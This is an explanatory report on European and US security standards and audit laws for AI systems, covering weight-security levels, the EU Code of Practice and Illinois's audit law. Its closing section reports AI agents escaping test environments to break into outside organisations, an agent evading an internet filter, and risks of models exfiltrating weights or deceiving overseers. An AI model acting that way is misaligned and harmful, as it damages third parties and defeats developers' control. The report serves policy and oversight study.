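Ordinary cybersecurity is outside the scope of prEN 18282, so a provider that follows the standard would still need a general security programme. The standard would be little help against an intruder who reached the recruiting firm's model with a stolen password, and the presumption of conformity would not cover the firm's password security. By contrast, half of the provisions in EN 304 223 restate ordinary security.

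CEN and CENELEC have also shortened the procedure, a change they call exceptional and temporary. If the enquiry goes well, the committee can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version, according to the *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This saves time, but a flaw that a national body reports during the enquiry could remain in the published standard. The remaining safeguard is the European Commission's review. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether each standard accurately reflects the law before citing it.

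Outsiders struggle to follow this work. The German edition of the draft costs at least 149.80 euros, whereas ETSI's standards are free. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to improve transparency in the bodies that develop the EU's AI standards. Companies with time to send engineers to committee meetings can help write what later counts as compliance, but job applicants rejected by a screening model usually can't.

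### When a provider may assess itself

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who carries out the conformity assessment. A notified body is an independent assessor that an EU country has designated to do these assessments.

| System | Who assesses it | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III other than biometrics, such as recruitment and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
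| Biometrics, such as remote identification by face | The provider, if it fully applies the harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under other EU laws, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The recruiting firm can therefore check its own model, write the technical documentation and sign a declaration of conformity without any outsider examining the model before it goes on sale. An authority may ask for the documents later. The date of prEN 18282 matters most to makers of biometric systems, because they must use a notified body if the set of harmonised standards is incomplete.

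The EU postponed these dates in the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026. The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. Legal 500 reports that late standards were one reason for the delay, but that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. If prEN 18282 is late again, providers will have to meet Article 15 without it.

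Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruiting firm that launches its screening model in November 2027 could keep selling it without meeting Article 15. Whether monthly retraining counts as a significant design change is likely to be disputed, as it was with NIST's rule on scanning. The exemption also gives the firm a reason to avoid redesigning an old model, even if the redesign would make it more secure.

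### RAND's security levels for model weights

The largest AI developers also face the danger that a thief will copy a model's weights and run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. EN 304 223 requires only "proportionate protections" for weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and proposed a more precise scale of five security levels, defined by which attackers a developer could probably stop.

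| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state-level hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
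| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels let a developer state which attackers it means to stop, and customers and governments can argue about whether that is enough. Verifying that a developer meets a level is much harder. An auditor can check whether the developer has the safeguards RAND associates with that level, but a full test of level 4 would by definition take 100 specialists working for a year. RAND did not think developers could reach level 5 at the time.

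Google DeepMind's 2025 update of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND's security levels for models with particular dangerous capabilities. The SL5 Task Force has worked on what level 5 would require in practice. The third draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from March 2025, set RAND's level 3 or an equivalent as the minimum for security, but the final version, published that July, left it out.

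### The EU Code and the Commission's powers

The Code is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they meet the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has systemic risk. Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code gives no presumption of conformity, and developers who don't sign it must show compliance another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only this chapter.

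Each signatory to the Code must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state external attackers. It must then adopt suitable safeguards, which are listed in an appendix. Signatories should track every copy of the weights, encrypt them, limit the interfaces that give access to them, and check the backgrounds of staff who could reach them. A signatory may use a different safeguard if it achieves the same objective.

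A developer is exempt from these commitments for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model. But the exemption may cover more models each time a company releases a stronger one with open weights.

An auditor can compare the safeguards with the goal and check them against the appendix, but the goal itself is harder to challenge. If a developer names criminal groups but not foreign intelligence services, the auditor has to argue that the developer's models are valuable enough to attract those services. The RAND minimum in the third draft would have required the developer to stop attackers up to at least level 3.

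The Code also requires developers to allocate responsibility for risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, distinguishes four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It includes a checklist for allocating them, which an auditor can use to see, for example, whether the same person is in charge of the security of the weights and vouches for it.

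Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. It sent requests for information that month. Article 91 requires each request to state its purpose and a deadline, and the Commission can fine a developer that supplies incorrect or misleading information. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A request is the first step of an inspection and is not evidence of a breach. The Commission chooses when to inspect, and the Act doesn't require these developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

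### Illinois requires an annual audit

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, follows the same template as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had wanted audits in those two states as well, but the provisions were dropped.

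The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish and follow a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the danger that a model circumvents oversight inside the company.

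The auditor checks whether the developer has met these duties, including following its own framework. The law does not set a minimum level of security, so a developer can fail on background checks only if it promised to do them.

The law requires the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. If a developer writes that it follows a voluntary baseline, such as EN 304 223 or NIST's overlays, it has to do so, and the auditor can check. Cautious lawyers may therefore advise developers to mention as few standards as possible.

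Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. As in ordinary certification, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. These experts often come from the few companies the law covers, so the first audits may rely on those companies' former employees.

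The auditor has a right to all the material it reasonably needs, without redactions. But the developer may require the auditor to read it on the premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect the weights, since information could be stolen from an auditor's laptop. They also make the auditor's work harder to retrace.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The two offices can request access to the report, but the developer may still redact parts of it, for example to protect trade secrets or its own security, and must describe and justify the redactions. A developer would redact the details of a weakness in weight security, so officials may learn that one exists without learning how serious it is.

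Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3%. Bad publicity from an audit report may be a stronger incentive to comply than the fines.

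### Other American approaches to audits

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require audits. Like the laws of California and Illinois, it requires developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports, and to send state officials their assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of serious incidents (DLA Piper, 2026). New York's officials will therefore depend mostly on the developers' own accounts.

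Two California bills took other approaches to audits. Both changed during drafting, and this paragraph describes their 2025 texts. SB 813 would have let the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Developers who volunteered for certification would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries or damage, which would have given them a reason to seek an audit but no reason to seek a strict one. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and would have let the public report auditors' misconduct to the agency.

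On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

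| Measure | Who undergoes an audit | Against what criteria | By whom | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Developers above the thresholds for computing and revenue | The law's duties and the developer's own framework | An independent auditor that the developer hires | The public and state officials, with redactions |
| California SB 813, 2025 text | Developers that volunteer | A plan written by the certifying organisation and approved by the Attorney General | That organisation | The Attorney General and legislature receive the organisation's annual report |
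| California AB 1405, 2025 text | No one new; it covers audits that other state laws require | Whatever those laws set | Auditors enrolled with the state | The firm under audit |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No one | None | No one | No audit report; officials see the developer's own risk and incident reports |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The six signatories | Their internal controls | An external auditor | No outsider has a legal right to see it |

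The Illinois law allows a federal document to replace its own rules if the document requires equivalent audits and incident reports. The accord is unlikely to qualify because it is voluntary and so requires neither. But if Illinois did accept a federal guidance document, a developer that chose to follow it and fell short would break state law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable.

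### When the developer's own agents are the attackers

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its AI agents could hack, some of the agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

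That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In October, CERT-In disclosed intrusions of the same kind in India.

Most security baselines were not written for cases where an AI agent breaks into another company's server. prEN 18282 defines cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties" and an incident as an event that compromises the AI system or its assets. Such an agent is not a third party to its developer, and its own system may be working normally throughout. The AI Act's high-risk rules also generally do not apply to testing before a system goes on the market.

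RAND's levels measure the resources an attacker needs to break in, but an agent under test is already inside the developer's systems. A developer could protect its weights at level 4 and still run its hacking tests on a network with a route to the internet. The problem in the Hugging Face case was not model theft.

EN 304 223 is more useful here than its introduction suggests. Under its rule on permissions, an agent that is supposed to attack a simulated company should have no access to real ones. An auditor could test this by bypassing the model, as the furniture retailer's auditor did with refunds, and trying every kind of outgoing connection from inside the test environment. These include the lookups that turn website names into addresses, which filters often overlook. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that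 in September an OpenAI agent got past such a filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

The EU's Code comes closest to covering security threats from the AI model itself. Its safeguards against insiders also cover a model that copies its own weights out of the company or sabotages its work, and it recommends isolated environments for models. Attacks by a model on other companies fall under the Code's separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as loss of control. An auditor who examined only the security commitments would therefore miss the risk of those attacks.

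Starting in 2028, audits in Illinois would cover how developers manage models that circumvent oversight. But the state defines reportable incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A break-in without injuries, like the one at Hugging Face, might not have to be reported.

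The developers responded mainly by pausing work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After further incidents, it paused training of its latest models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

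In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could check each new test environment before the agents start work, which an annual auditor can't do. But these commitments are promises, and the companies can still decide what the evaluators may see and whether to act on their warnings. OpenAI also called for mandatory national regulation.
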